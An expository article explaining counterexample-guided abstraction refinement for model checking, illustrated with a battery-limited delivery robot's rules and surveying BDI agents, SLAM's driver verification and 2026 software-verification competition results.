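# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for agent programs, and whether it can certify deployed AI agents

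## What do model checkers examine, and what is a BDI agent?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a technique for proving that a program never enters a state its designers want to rule out. It belongs to model checking, a family of automatic methods that search through everything a system could do. Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, started the field independently in 1981 and shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. *Introduction to model checking* (Clarke, Henzinger and Veith, 2018) reports that industry now uses it widely on both hardware and software. CEGAR reduces the computation this search needs by checking a small, simplified model of the program and adding detail only where a false alarm shows that detail is missing. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues made this process fully automatic in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction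 Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*.

An agent here is a program that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents choose their actions using explicit rules that a person can read. Many newer agents use a neural network or a language model instead.

### A robot with a battery

Consider a delivery robot with a single charger. Two whole numbers from 0 to 100 describe it: b is the charge left in the battery, and d is the distance from the charger. The robot starts at the charger with a full battery, so b = 100 and d = 0. Its program has three rules, in which ":=" means "becomes":

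- OUT: if b > d + 1, then b := b − 1 and d := d + 1.
- HOME: if d > 0 and b ≤ d + 1, then b := b − 1 and d := d − 1.
- CHARGE: if d = 0, then b := 100.

OUT moves the robot one step further away, and HOME moves it one step back. Each action uses one unit of charge. The designer worries that the robot will be stranded in a corridor, so the bad state is b = 0 with d > 0.

A state of this system is one pair of values for b and d. A transition is a single step from one state to the next under one of the rules, and the state space consists of all the states and transitions. At the start, (100, 0), the conditions of both OUT and CHARGE hold. OUT leads to (99, 1), while CHARGE leaves the state unchanged. The program does not specify which rule fires, so a model of the robot has to include both transitions. A path is a sequence of states in which a transition leads from each state to the next, such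 as (100, 0), (99, 1), (98, 2). A state is reachable if some path from the start ends in it.

*Model Checking*, the 2009 Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, represents such a system as a structure M with a set S of states, a transition relation R ⊆ S × S, usually a start state s₀, and a labelling L that lists the basic facts true in each state. For the robot, L labels exactly 100 states "bad", those with b = 0 and d from 1 to 100. A safety property requires that the system never reach a specified kind of bad state. The lecture summarizes this as "nothing bad happens", and the formula is G¬bad, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not".

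Any violation of a safety property happens after finitely many steps, so an engineer can write it down and replay it. However, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as a post in the newsletter Computer Things points out. Without OUT in its program, the robot would stay on its charger forever and deliver no mail, but it would still be safe. The requirement that the mail eventually arrives is a liveness property ("something good happens"), which needs a separate proof.

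The program is safe only if a robot that starts at (100, 0) can never reach a state from which it will end up stranded. One such state is (3, 40). HOME applies there, and applying it three times takes the robot through (2, 39) and (1, 38) to (0, 37), where it is stranded. It isn't obvious from the rules whether the robot can reach such a state from (100, 0).

### Searching every state

A model checker answers that question by search. In its simplest form, it starts from the start state and computes every state one transition away, then every state one transition beyond those, and so on, recording each state it reaches. If it finds a bad state, it traces the steps back to the start and prints the path, which is called a counterexample. If it runs out of new states and none of the recorded ones is bad, the property holds on every path, including the endless ones, because no path can leave the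 recorded set. In his part of the Turing lecture, Clarke stresses that counterexamples are so useful in debugging that some engineers run model checkers only to get them.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, compare model checking with testing and theorem proving. Testing is fast, but it generally covers only some of the possible runs, so it cannot guarantee that a property holds in all of them. Theorem proving covers every run but usually needs an expert to guide it. Model checking also covers every run and seldom needs an expert, but it takes a lot of computing time and memory.

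A single formula can describe many states, so they don't have to be listed one by one. For example, b > d + 1 describes 4,950 of the robot's states. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers work on formulas like this. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, use the name for any program that tries to determine whether formulas of some class are satisfiable in some theory. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. The theory fixes what the symbols mean, for instance by requiring "+" and "<" to follow the laws of whole-number arithmetic.

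To check whether OUT could ever be the step that strands the robot, an engineer can give the solver the formula b > d + 1, b − 1 = 0 and d + 1 > 0, with d at least 0. The equation forces b to be 1, which forces d below 0, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". For HOME the formula is d > 0, b ≤ d + 1, b − 1 = 0 and d − 1 > 0, and the solver can return b = 1 and d = 2 as a solution. That solution concerns only one step. To find out whether the robot can ever be at (1, 2), the engineer has to examine the paths it can take.

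In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories: Introduction and Applications*, de Moura and Bjørner show how such a solver works using a formula about a single number a: "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5".

1. The solver replaces each inequality with a plain true-or-false letter, which gives "not p, and p or q".
2. A fast procedure for formulas of that simpler kind proposes p false and q true.
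3. A component that knows arithmetic rejects the proposal, since no number is at least 5 without being at least 3.
4. The solver adds this fact as a new condition, "p or not q", and tries again. Now nothing fits, so the original formula is unsatisfiable.

Solvers can also take on whole paths. Barrett and Tinelli describe a system by two formulas, I for its initial states and Tr for the relation between a state and its successor. The robot's I is simply b = 100 and d = 0. If P is the property that should hold, the formula

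I[x₀] ∧ Tr[x₀, x₁] ∧ … ∧ Tr[xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ] ∧ ¬P[xᵢ]

is satisfiable exactly when some path of i steps ends in a violation. (The sign ∧ means "and", and each x stands for one full state.) A property that is true in all reachable states is an invariant. Failing to find a violation within i steps does not by itself establish one, because a longer path might still go wrong.

### Why the number of states gets out of hand

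The robot has 101 × 101 = 10,201 states, which a computer can search in an instant. Real agents track more than two numbers. If the robot had ten more yes-or-no beliefs, such as whether it is carrying a parcel or whether the lift is working, each would double the number of states. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, to 10,445,824, and another ten bring it to about 10.7 billion. Adding a second robot also multiplies the states. Two of the original robots in one building have 10,201 × 10,201 joint states, or roughly 104 million.

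This growth is called the state explosion problem. Together, n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states, and Clarke notes in the Turing lecture that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method avoids this problem in the worst case. The obstacle is the size of the state graph, since for one widely used logic the search time grows only in proportion to that size. In the same lecture, Emerson put the limit of plain enumeration at about a million states. Computers now have far more memory, but a thousand times the memory makes room for only about ten more yes-or-no beliefs.

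Storing sets of states in compact form has helped a great deal with circuits, allowing researchers to check examples with more than 10²⁰ states and later more than 10¹²⁰. Software tends to be less regular than hardware and benefits less. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe abstraction, which leaves out whatever has no bearing on the property, as the most general and flexible remedy. If no rule that moves or charges the robot mentions the lift, the lift can be left out, which halves the number of states.

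### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

The robot's rules are a minimal example of BDI programming, which grew out of work in the 1980s on how people form intentions and act on them. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, from 1987, was an influential early system. In 1996 Rao distilled its main features into a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* that composing a plan from scratch takes too much computation for a system with tight deadlines, so many designers have their agents choose among plans that a programmer wrote in advance.

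An AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, a set of simple statements that it currently takes to be true, such as "the battery is low". Its goals are states of the world to bring about or questions to answer from its beliefs. Each plan rule in its plan library has a triggering event, a context (a condition on beliefs) and a body, which lists the actions to take and any subgoals to pursue. Its intentions are the plans it has adopted but not finished.

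Onyedinma, Gavigan and Esfandiari (2020), in *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI*, built a real agent of this kind, a prototype mail robot for the tunnels under Carleton University in Ottawa. They mounted a Raspberry Pi computer on the development version of a Roomba vacuum cleaner and wrote the robot's behaviour in AgentSpeak. One plan rule applies when the goal of delivering mail comes up and the robot believes that its battery is low and knows where the dock is. The robot then forgets its current destination, makes the dock its destination, goes there, and takes up the delivery goal again. It believes that its battery is low once the charge is at 25% or less.

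An agent like this repeats a reasoning cycle, described here using the scheme of Vieira and colleagues. The example robot starts the cycle at b = 70 and d = 30. It takes in messages and sensor readings and updates its beliefs. A change in beliefs counts as an event, and the agent selects one event to handle. It gathers the relevant plans, whose triggers match the event, and keeps the applicable ones, whose contexts follow from its current beliefs. Since 70 is greater than 31, OUT is applicable, and the other two rules are not. If several plans are applicable, a selection function supplied by the programmer picks one. The chosen plan joins the agent's intentions. Each intention is a stack, so a plan for a subgoal can sit on top of the plan that called for it. Finally, the agent selects an intention, executes its next step, removes anything completed, and begins the next cycle at b = 69 and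 d = 31.

The example's rules have no triggering event. Dennis and colleagues call such rules reactive plans, and the agent checks only whether their condition follows from its present state. Conditions can refer to goals as well as beliefs. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced GOAL, a language in which the agent keeps a goal base beside its belief base and cannot have as a goal anything it already believes to be true.

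An agent's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its rules are easy to read. Onyedinma and colleagues write that a low-battery signal makes their robot drop all its other plans and look for a dock. But in the plans they print, the battery is among the conditions for pursuing the delivery goal, not among those for following the line on the floor. How soon a robot halfway down a tunnel turns back therefore depends on when it next considers the delivery goal. The low-battery threshold is also 25% at every distance from the dock, whereas HOME compares charge with distance. The team evaluated the prototype by watching it drive a test course and timing the messages between its parts, which gives evidence only about the runs they watched. A model checker could use the same rules and a description of the tunnels to check the runs they did not watch.

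A neural network could replace the three rules. Any function from states to actions is a policy, and a neural policy computes the action by passing b and d through layers of arithmetic whose coefficients come from training. It might choose the same actions as OUT, HOME and CHARGE in nearly every state, but it contains no explicit condition such as "b > d + 1" for an engineer to inspect or a verification tool to extract. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) draws a similar contrast for language models, describing their reasoning as powerful and flexible but only BDI decisions as "formally grounded and predictable". BDI terms can also be applied to generative agents, though this does not supply the missing conditions. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) matches beliefs with a generative agent's memory and picture of the world, desires with its goals and constraints, and intentions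 with its structured plans and queued tool calls.

Even with readable rules, the proof is about a model. The robot's model assumes that every step uses exactly one unit of charge and that the beliefs about b and d are correct. An ageing battery or a slope in the tunnel could make a step use two. In the Turing lecture, Sifakis asks for faithful models, meaning models with a checkable relation to the real system, so that whatever holds of the model holds of the system. Engineers could already generate such models for circuits. Software was harder, and Sifakis wrote that nobody yet knew how to do it in the same detail for systems that combine software and hardware, where timing and energy must be included. A delivery robot is such a system, and CEGAR deliberately simplifies its model further. When can we learn something about an agent in use from a proof about a simplified model?

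## How does counterexample-guided abstraction refinement work?

A proof about a simplified model carries over to the real system if the model allows everything the real system can do. Such a model, called an over-approximation, may also allow things the real system cannot do, and these cause the false alarms that guide CEGAR.

### Grouping states by predicates

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state. The delivery robot is stranded when its battery is empty and it is away from the charger, so two predicates, b = 0 and d = 0, are enough to describe the danger. Predicate abstraction puts all states that give the same answers into one group and treats the group as a single abstract state. The robot's 10,201 states then shrink to four:

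| Abstract state | b = 0? | d = 0? | Real states in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| docked | no | yes | 100 |
| away | no | no | 10,000 |
| stranded | yes | no | 100 |
| flat | yes | yes | 1 |

The robot starts in "docked", and "stranded" is the bad state. "Flat" means the battery is empty but the robot is at the charger, where it can recharge.

The abstract model also needs transitions. Clarke and colleagues define them by existential abstraction. Let h be the function that assigns each real state to its group, and let R be the real transition relation. The abstract relation R̂ is then

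R̂(g₁, g₂) if and only if there are states s₁ and s₂ with h(s₁) = g₁, h(s₂) = g₂ and R(s₁, s₂).

A group is an initial abstract state if it contains at least one real start state. The abstract model has a transition from one group to another if at least one state in the first has a step into the second, even if no other state in the first does. OUT takes (100, 0) to (99, 1), so there is a transition from docked to away. HOME takes (1, 2) to (0, 1), so there is also one from away to stranded. HOME leads from away to all four groups, and CHARGE leads from docked or flat to docked. A stranded robot has no charge left to move, so no transition leaves that group.

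A theorem prover or an SMT solver can find these transitions without visiting every state. Graf and Saidi used a theorem prover in their 1997 paper *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, which introduced predicate abstraction. For each abstract state, rule and predicate, their tool tries to prove two claims, that the predicate holds after every such step and that it fails after every such step. If it can prove neither, the abstract model allows both truth values. For OUT from docked, the assumptions are b ≠ 0, d = 0 and b > d + 1. They imply b − 1 ≠ 0 and d + 1 ≠ 0, so the only successor is away. For HOME from away, none of the four claims follows, so the abstract model includes all four successors.

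If the prover misses a valid proof, the abstract model includes an unnecessary transition. It still includes every necessary one, so a weak prover can cause more false alarms but not a false proof of safety.

The method also works when there are infinitely many states. Graf and Saidi applied it to a Philips communication protocol that sends packets of messages and gives up after a fixed number of retries. They left both the packet size and the number of retries open, so the states could not be enumerated. Using 19 predicates taken from the protocol's conditions, their tool built an abstract model of 475 states in five hours. Earlier proofs of the same protocol needed experts to supply strong auxiliary invariants. However, when an abstraction was too coarse, the user still had to think of another predicate.

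### Why "safe" carries over and "unsafe" may not

Suppose the real system has a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from a start state to a bad state. The group h(s₀) is an initial abstract state because it contains s₀. For each step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, there is an abstract transition from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁), because sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are the pair of states that the definition requires. So h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is a path in the abstract model that ends in a bad group. Therefore, if the abstract model has no path to a bad group, the real system has no path to a bad state.

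The argument requires that no group contain both bad and harmless states. Including every predicate from the property among the chosen predicates guarantees this. Clarke and colleagues prove the result for a much wider class of properties, those that make a claim about all paths, including many liveness properties.

An abstract path may have no matching real path, because the real transition that produces one abstract step may end in a different state from the one where the next begins. In the robot's abstract model, OUT leads from docked to away and HOME leads from away to stranded. The real robot can't follow this path, because its first OUT takes it to (99, 1), and HOME strands it only from states such as (1, 2). An abstract path to failure that no real path follows is called a spurious counterexample.

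Clarke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that the light always eventually turns red again. Suppose an engineer merges green and yellow into one abstract state, "go". The real step from green to yellow becomes a step from go to go, so the abstract light can stay on go forever and violate the property, although the real light satisfies it.

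### The loop

CEGAR repeats the following steps:

1. Choose some initial predicates and build the abstract model.
2. Run a model checker on it. If no bad group is reachable, the real system is safe and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, replay the abstract counterexample on the real system. If some real path follows it, report that path as a bug.
4. If no real path follows it, add predicates that rule it out, rebuild the abstract model and return to step 2.

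Clarke and colleagues use the conditions in the property and the program as the initial predicates. In one of their examples, two variables x and y range over 0, 1 and 2, and the conditions on them are x = y, x < y and y = 2. Grouping the nine pairs of values by which conditions they satisfy gives five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same group because both satisfy only x = y.

For the robot, this recipe would add OUT's condition, b > d + 1, but the false alarm would remain. OUT can lead from (2, 0) to (1, 1), where b > d + 1 is false. It is also false at (1, 2), where HOME strands the robot, so (1, 1) and (1, 2) share a group. The simpler starting point with b = 0 and d = 0 has the same problem with fewer abstract states.

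The replay in step 3 works forwards with sets of states. Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be the groups on the abstract path. S₁ contains the start states in g₁. The forward image of a set contains every state that some state in the set can reach in one step. Each later set Sᵢ contains the states in the forward image of Sᵢ₋₁ that are also in gᵢ. If any of the sets is empty, the counterexample is spurious. Otherwise it is real, and the tool can recover a concrete path by working back from any state in Sₙ.

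On the robot's path through docked, away and stranded, the replay gives

- S₁ = {(100, 0)}
- S₂ = {(99, 1)}
- S₃ = ∅

S₃ is empty because HOME does not apply at (99, 1). Only OUT applies there, and it leads to (98, 2), which is still in away. Clarke and colleagues use "failure state" to mean the last group the replay can enter, which is away in this case. They sort the real states inside it into three kinds.

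Dead-end states are the ones that the replay reached but could not leave for the next group. Here there is one, (99, 1). Exit states have a step into the next group, but the replay cannot reach them. Clarke and colleagues call these "bad states", but "exit states" avoids confusion with the bad states of a safety property. The robot example has 99 of them, from (1, 2) to (1, 100). The remaining 9,900 states in the group are irrelevant to this counterexample.

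The false alarm arises because the dead-end state and the exit states are in the same group. Any refinement that separates them removes this counterexample, no matter which groups the irrelevant states are in.

The traffic light's counterexample is endless, so its replay is slightly different. A tool could check whether a real path can follow the abstract loop round after round, but the check needs a limit. Clarke and colleagues prove that m + 1 rounds are enough, where m is the number of real states in the smallest group on the loop. The group "go" contains two colours, so three rounds suffice. After red, a real path can reach green in the first round and yellow in the second, but it cannot stay in "go" for a third, since yellow leads only to red. The counterexample is spurious, and the remedy is to separate green from yellow.

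### Where new predicates come from

Listing dead-end and exit states one by one is impractical for a large program and impossible for one with infinitely many states. Software verification tools instead look for a formula that separates the two kinds of state. Such formulas have two common sources.

One is the weakest precondition. For a rule and a condition φ, this is the largest set of states from which every step under the rule ends in a state satisfying φ. For rules like the robot's, Graf and Saidi write it as an implication: if the rule's condition holds, then φ holds with the new values substituted for the old. Take HOME, and let φ be "the robot is not stranded", or ¬(b = 0 ∧ d > 0). Substitution gives

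if d > 0 and b ≤ d + 1, then ¬(b − 1 = 0 ∧ d − 1 > 0),

which simplifies to ¬(b = 1 ∧ d > 1). The new predicates are b = 1 and d > 1. They separate (99, 1) from all 99 exit states, so the path OUT, HOME disappears.

A longer counterexample takes its place. The abstract robot can now go OUT, OUT, HOME, HOME, where the last two steps correspond to the real steps from (2, 3) to (1, 2) to (0, 1). Another weakest precondition adds the predicates b = 2 and d > 2, the next one adds b = 3 and d > 3, and so on. The sets "b = k and d > k", for k from 0 to 99, together contain exactly the states where b < d. Each round handles only one more value of b, so refinement could take close to a hundred rounds to capture this simple condition.

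The other source is the Craig interpolant, named after the logician William Craig. Cut the spurious path in two and write each half as a formula, with a subscript for the number of steps taken so far. The first half, A, describes the start and the OUT step:

b₀ = 100, d₀ = 0, b₀ > d₀ + 1, b₁ = b₀ − 1, d₁ = d₀ + 1.

The second half, B, describes the HOME step and the bad state:

d₁ > 0, b₁ ≤ d₁ + 1, b₂ = b₁ − 1, d₂ = d₁ − 1, b₂ = 0, d₂ > 0.

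A and B cannot both be true, since the path is spurious. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only the variables that A and B share. Here the shared variables are b₁ and d₁, which describe the robot at the cut. A implies b₁ = 99 and d₁ = 1, while B implies b₁ = 1 and d₁ ≥ 2. The formula b₁ ≥ d₁ is true in the first case and false in the second, so it is an interpolant. Dropping the subscripts gives the predicate b ≥ d.

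Many other formulas would qualify. The narrowest is b = 99 ∧ d = 1, which describes the one state the robot can actually be in. The widest is ¬(b = 1 ∧ d > 1), the weakest precondition from before. In *Predicate Abstraction for Program Verification*, Jhala, Podelski and Rybalchenko treat refinement as solving a set of constraints, with a least solution, a greatest solution and interpolants in between. *Formalizing Counterexample-driven Refinement with Weakest Preconditions* (Ball, 2004) uses both weakest preconditions and interpolants to describe SLAM, Microsoft's abstraction-refinement tool for software.

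### Proving that the robot is safe

The predicate b ≥ d does much more than remove one path. It holds at the start, since 100 ≥ 0, and every rule preserves it:

- OUT applies only if b > d + 1. For whole numbers this means b ≥ d + 2, so b − 1 ≥ d + 1 after the step.
- HOME subtracts 1 from both b and d, so the larger stays at least as large as the other.
- CHARGE applies only if d = 0, and it sets b to 100.

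An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds in every reachable state, however long the path. In a stranded state, b is 0 and d is positive, so b ≥ d is false. The robot therefore never gets stranded.

The model checker reaches the same conclusion by search. With the three predicates b = 0, d = 0 and b ≥ d, the abstract robot can reach only three abstract states: docked, flat, and the part of away where b ≥ d. The robot could enter stranded from there only by running HOME from a state with b = 1 and d ≥ 2, and no such state satisfies b ≥ d. The checker's second run finds no counterexample, so the loop ends after one refinement.

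A real run does pass through one of those three states, flat. The robot drives out for 50 steps to (50, 50), turns round, and arrives at the charger with no charge left. The designer learns from this run that the program satisfies the safety property with no margin.

Checking every reachable state would also have worked, since the real robot can reach only 101. But with a battery of a million units and a correspondingly long corridor, it would mean checking 1,000,001 states, while the abstract proof would still need only three.

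The outcome depends heavily on which interpolant the solver returns. The formula b ≥ 99 also follows from A and contradicts B, but to use it, the tool needs another predicate for the start. This is because Jhala and colleagues require a chain of conditions along the path, in which each condition and the next step together imply the following condition. The condition b ≥ d works both before and after OUT, but using b ≥ 99 after OUT requires the chain to begin with b ≥ 100, since OUT would take the robot from (99, 0) to a charge of 98.

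Adding b ≥ 100 and b ≥ 99 removes the path OUT, HOME, but the checker then reports OUT, OUT, HOME, which is one step longer. If the solver then produces b ≥ 98, the next counterexample is longer again. Even all the predicates from b ≥ 1 to b ≥ 100 would not be enough. They determine b exactly, but the abstract model still records only whether d is zero, and it contains a 100-step path to stranded. A proof needs a fact that connects the charge to the distance.

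Jhala and McMillan's *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* shows the same failure in a short, ordinary program that copies i into x and j into y, then subtracts 1 from both x and y until x is 0. If i and j were equal, y should then be 0 too. Refinement by weakest preconditions yields x = 0 and y = 0, then x = 1 and y = 1, and so on without end. The predicates i = j, x = 0 and x = y would be enough. Refinement with interpolants can fail similarly, producing x = i − 1 after one round of the loop and x = i − 2 after two.

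The paper's remedy is to restrict the formulas that the solver may return. At first, the solver may use no numerical constant other than 0. If it finds no interpolant within that limit, the tool raises the limit to 1, then 2, and so on. The rationale is that loop invariants rarely contain large constants. For the robot, such a limit would exclude b ≥ 99 immediately and still allow b ≥ d, which contains no constant.

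### The smallest refinement is hard to find

A tool should add as little detail as possible, because n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ abstract states. Clarke and colleagues study how hard it is to find the coarsest refinement, the one that separates dead-end states from exit states with the fewest new groups.

Their tool, aSMV, collects variables that occur together in conditions into clusters, then splits the possible values of each cluster instead of splitting a group one state at a time. With two clusters, a group is like a grid, and the tool can cut it only along whole rows and columns. In one of their examples, one way of cutting a group with three rows and three columns yields six new groups, while a better way yields four.

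Finding the best cut is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody has an algorithm that is fast in every case. Clarke and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the problem of dividing a network into the fewest groups in which every member is linked to every other. They also sketch an argument that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even approximate the smallest size well.

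The irrelevant states cause the difficulty. Each can be grouped with the dead-end states or with the exit states, and the choice for one affects which rows and columns the tool can merge elsewhere. Without irrelevant states, a fast algorithm finds the unique coarsest refinement. aSMV therefore treats every irrelevant state as an exit state and runs the fast algorithm. The resulting refinement always removes the spurious counterexample but may create more groups than necessary.

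### A test on a Fujitsu processor

Clarke and colleagues used aSMV to check how the components of a multimedia processor that Fujitsu was developing exchange data over shared connections, or buses. The chip's full description was about 61,500 lines long. Before the automatic method was applied, people removed the units irrelevant to this question, and Fujitsu's engineers then abstracted away the data path. That left about 500 latches, circuit elements that each store one bit. Five hundred bits allow more than 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. The researchers translated the reduced design into roughly 10,000 lines of code for their checker.

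Two of the best model checkers of the time failed on this design. aSMV abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, completed the check after three refinements on a 200 MHz PC, and found a subtle, previously unknown error. The experiment is good evidence that automatic refinement can handle designs on which direct search fails, although engineers had already simplified the starting model considerably by hand.

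The team also compared aSMV, on seven smaller designs, with a checker that only discards variables with no influence on the property. aSMV was faster on all seven, by factors of about 1.2 to about 41. The largest gain came on an industrial design with 190 variables, of which aSMV abstracted 173.

*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, the 2000 conference paper in which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues first presented CEGAR, traces the idea of learning from false alarms to R. P. Kurshan's earlier localization reduction. Kurshan's method starts with the parts of a system closest to the property and lets all other variables take any value at any time. When a counterexample proves spurious, the method brings some of those variables back. Each variable is either kept in full or left unconstrained. The robot's safety property mentions both b and d, so localization would keep both in full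 and save nothing. Predicate abstraction can keep the comparison b ≥ d and drop the exact numbers.

### Does the loop always end?

The loop always ends for a finite system, because every refinement splits at least one group and a group with a single state cannot be split. In the worst case, the loop continues until each real state has its own group. The abstract model is then as large as the original, and no false alarms remain. Clarke and colleagues conclude that their method always finds either a proof or a real counterexample, for properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops. For the robot, the worst case is 10,201 groups. The guarantee is of little practical use for a design with 500 latches, because the computer would run out of memory long before the loop finished.

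Programs whose variables can grow without limit have infinitely many states, so the argument no longer applies, but the refinement loop can still end quickly. Jhala and colleagues work through a program, with no limit on the size of its numbers, that starts with y ≥ z, adds 1 to x until x is at least y, and then asserts that x ≥ z. An abstract model that records only the current line produces a false alarm in which the program skips its loop and violates the assertion. Refinement finds the predicates y ≥ z and x ≥ z, and the second check proves the program correct.

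Jhala and colleagues observe that their procedure never analyses the same counterexample twice, so each round makes some progress. But a program with infinitely many states can have infinitely many counterexamples. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani, in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, point out that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a bad state is reachable. Therefore, no rule for choosing predicates can always succeed.

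Some rules for choosing predicates still work better than others. Ball and colleagues give an example in which a loop increases x forever, and the code after it can reach an error only if y equals 25 and then, immediately afterwards, does not. A procedure that collects predicates forwards from the start keeps adding x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and never reaches the contradictory tests on y. They prove that suitable refinement backwards from the error succeeds whenever an idealised method would. In that method, an oracle chooses which conditions to drop from the description of the reachable states as the analysis proceeds.

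Jhala and McMillan's procedure gradually relaxes its limit on constants. This guarantees that if some finite set of predicates is enough to prove a program safe, the procedure will eventually find such a set, provided that the solver always finds an interpolant within the current limit when one exists. Jhala and McMillan put no bound on how long this takes, and if no finite set is enough, the procedure may run forever on a safe program.

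## How well does it work on ordinary software?

Engineers have applied CEGAR to ordinary programs since about 2000, and their results are a benchmark for what it might do for agents. One of the first tools was Microsoft's SLAM, which checks whether a C program obeys the rules of the interfaces it calls. A typical rule is that a program must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock, a mechanism that stops two parts of a system from using the same resource at once.

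### From C to a Boolean program

*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective by SLAM's developers, describes how the tool works. An engineer writes the locking rule as a small state machine that records whether the lock is free or taken, and signals an error if the program acquires a taken lock or releases a free one. SLAM inserts this machine into the program, so the program obeys the rule exactly when it cannot reach the error state.

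SLAM then builds a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls as the original but only true-or-false variables. Each variable stands for one predicate. Where the original tests a condition that no predicate covers, the Boolean program may take either branch.

In the retrospective's example, a piece of code acquires a lock if x > 0, does some work, and releases the lock if x > 0. The first Boolean program has one variable, which records whether the lock is taken. It allows either outcome at each test of x, so the model checker finds a path that skips the acquisition but still releases the lock. The real program cannot follow that path, because x > 0 would have to be false at the first test and true at the second, and x does not change in between. SLAM adds the predicate x > 0, and the second check proves that the code obeys the rule. The model never includes the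 buffers and the counter that the code works on.

### What SLAM found in Windows drivers

Microsoft combined SLAM with ready-made rules in Static Driver Verifier (SDV), a product for developers of device drivers, the programs Windows uses to operate disks, network cards and other hardware. A driver is not a complete program, because Windows calls it and it calls Windows. The SDV team therefore wrote a main procedure that calls the driver, and stubs, simplified versions of the Windows functions that the driver uses. A stub should over-approximate the real function, since SDV could otherwise report a faulty driver as correct.

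The first version found about one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers that Microsoft had already tested well. During the development of Windows 7, the team ran version 2.0 after all the other tools, and it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. For drivers written to an older interface, 90% of the reported defects were real, and 3.5% of the checks gave no result. For a newer interface, 98% of the reported defects were real, and 0.04% of the checks gave no result. SLAM replays each counterexample on the C code, so the false alarms probably come mostly from the stubs.

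Checking 100 drivers against 80 rules took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, or 13.5 seconds per check on average. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines. More than 97% of the checks ended with a proof or a bug within the 20-minute limit. The tool's developers reported these figures themselves, and they had no reliable data on bugs in other companies' drivers.

Drivers suit the method because most of the rules concern the order of calls, so a model that keeps the program's control flow and a few facts about its data is usually enough to check them. Thousands of drivers also share the same interfaces, which makes the rules worth the effort of writing. Of the 210 or so rules in SDV 2.0, experts in formal verification wrote only 60, while software engineers and interns wrote or reworked the rest.

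Microsoft wrote the rules for the newer interface while still designing it. If a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface. This may partly explain the better figures, although drivers for the newer interface are also simpler. SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines.

### Adding predicates only where they are needed

SLAM rebuilds its Boolean program in every round. BLAST, a tool from the University of California, Berkeley, avoids much of this work through lazy abstraction, which the survey *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes. BLAST grows a graph outwards from the start of the program. Each node combines a location in the code with a formula that covers the states possible there. When a path to an error turns out to be spurious, BLAST adds the predicates it gets from interpolation only at the locations that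 need them, and keeps the parts of the graph that the refinement does not affect.

In the lock example, x > 0 matters only between the first test and the second. Tracking predicates only where they matter can greatly reduce the number of possible combinations. Suppose a proof needs 20 predicates, but never more than four at any one location. A single list for the whole program allows up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations at each location, while separate lists allow at most 2⁴ = 16.

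BLAST's successor, CPAchecker, is an open-source framework that began in 2007 at Simon Fraser University. It lets users combine predicate abstraction with many other kinds of analysis. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), CPAchecker has helped find more than 240 bugs in Linux device drivers.

### The 2026 competition

The Software Verification Competition (SV-COMP) compares tools every year on public programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on 36,402 tasks in C. In each task, a tool has 15 minutes of processor time to determine whether a program has a certain property, such as never reaching an error or never misusing memory. The tool earns two points for a correct proof and one for finding a real bug, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof.

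UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, won overall and solved 16,550 tasks, or 45%. It runs a CEGAR loop that finds why one path is impossible, then discards all other paths that are impossible for the same reason. CPAchecker solved more tasks, 21,632 or 59%, but came second because each main category has equal weight in the overall score, regardless of size. Symbiotic came third, solving 44%. It relies mainly on symbolic execution, which follows individual paths with symbols in place of input values.

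UAutomizer ranked first for proofs and Symbiotic for finding bugs. Goblint came close to UAutomizer on proofs, with 22,673 points against 25,637, and used 24 hours of processor time against 200. Goblint uses abstract interpretation, which computes with approximations chosen in advance, such as the range of values a variable can take. The comparison does not isolate the effect of CEGAR, because CPAchecker and UAutomizer both combine it with other techniques.

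The results page of SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) breaks the scores down by type of program. As shares of the maximum score, they are:

| Type of program | Tasks | CPAchecker | UAutomizer | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux drivers (reaching an error) | 2,318 | 65% | 62% | Mopsa, 78% |
| Loops | 764 | 60% | 65% | aise, 74% |
| Linked lists (memory safety) | 134 | 84% | 9% | PredatorHP, 92% |
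| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | 38% | 53% | Deagle, 82% |
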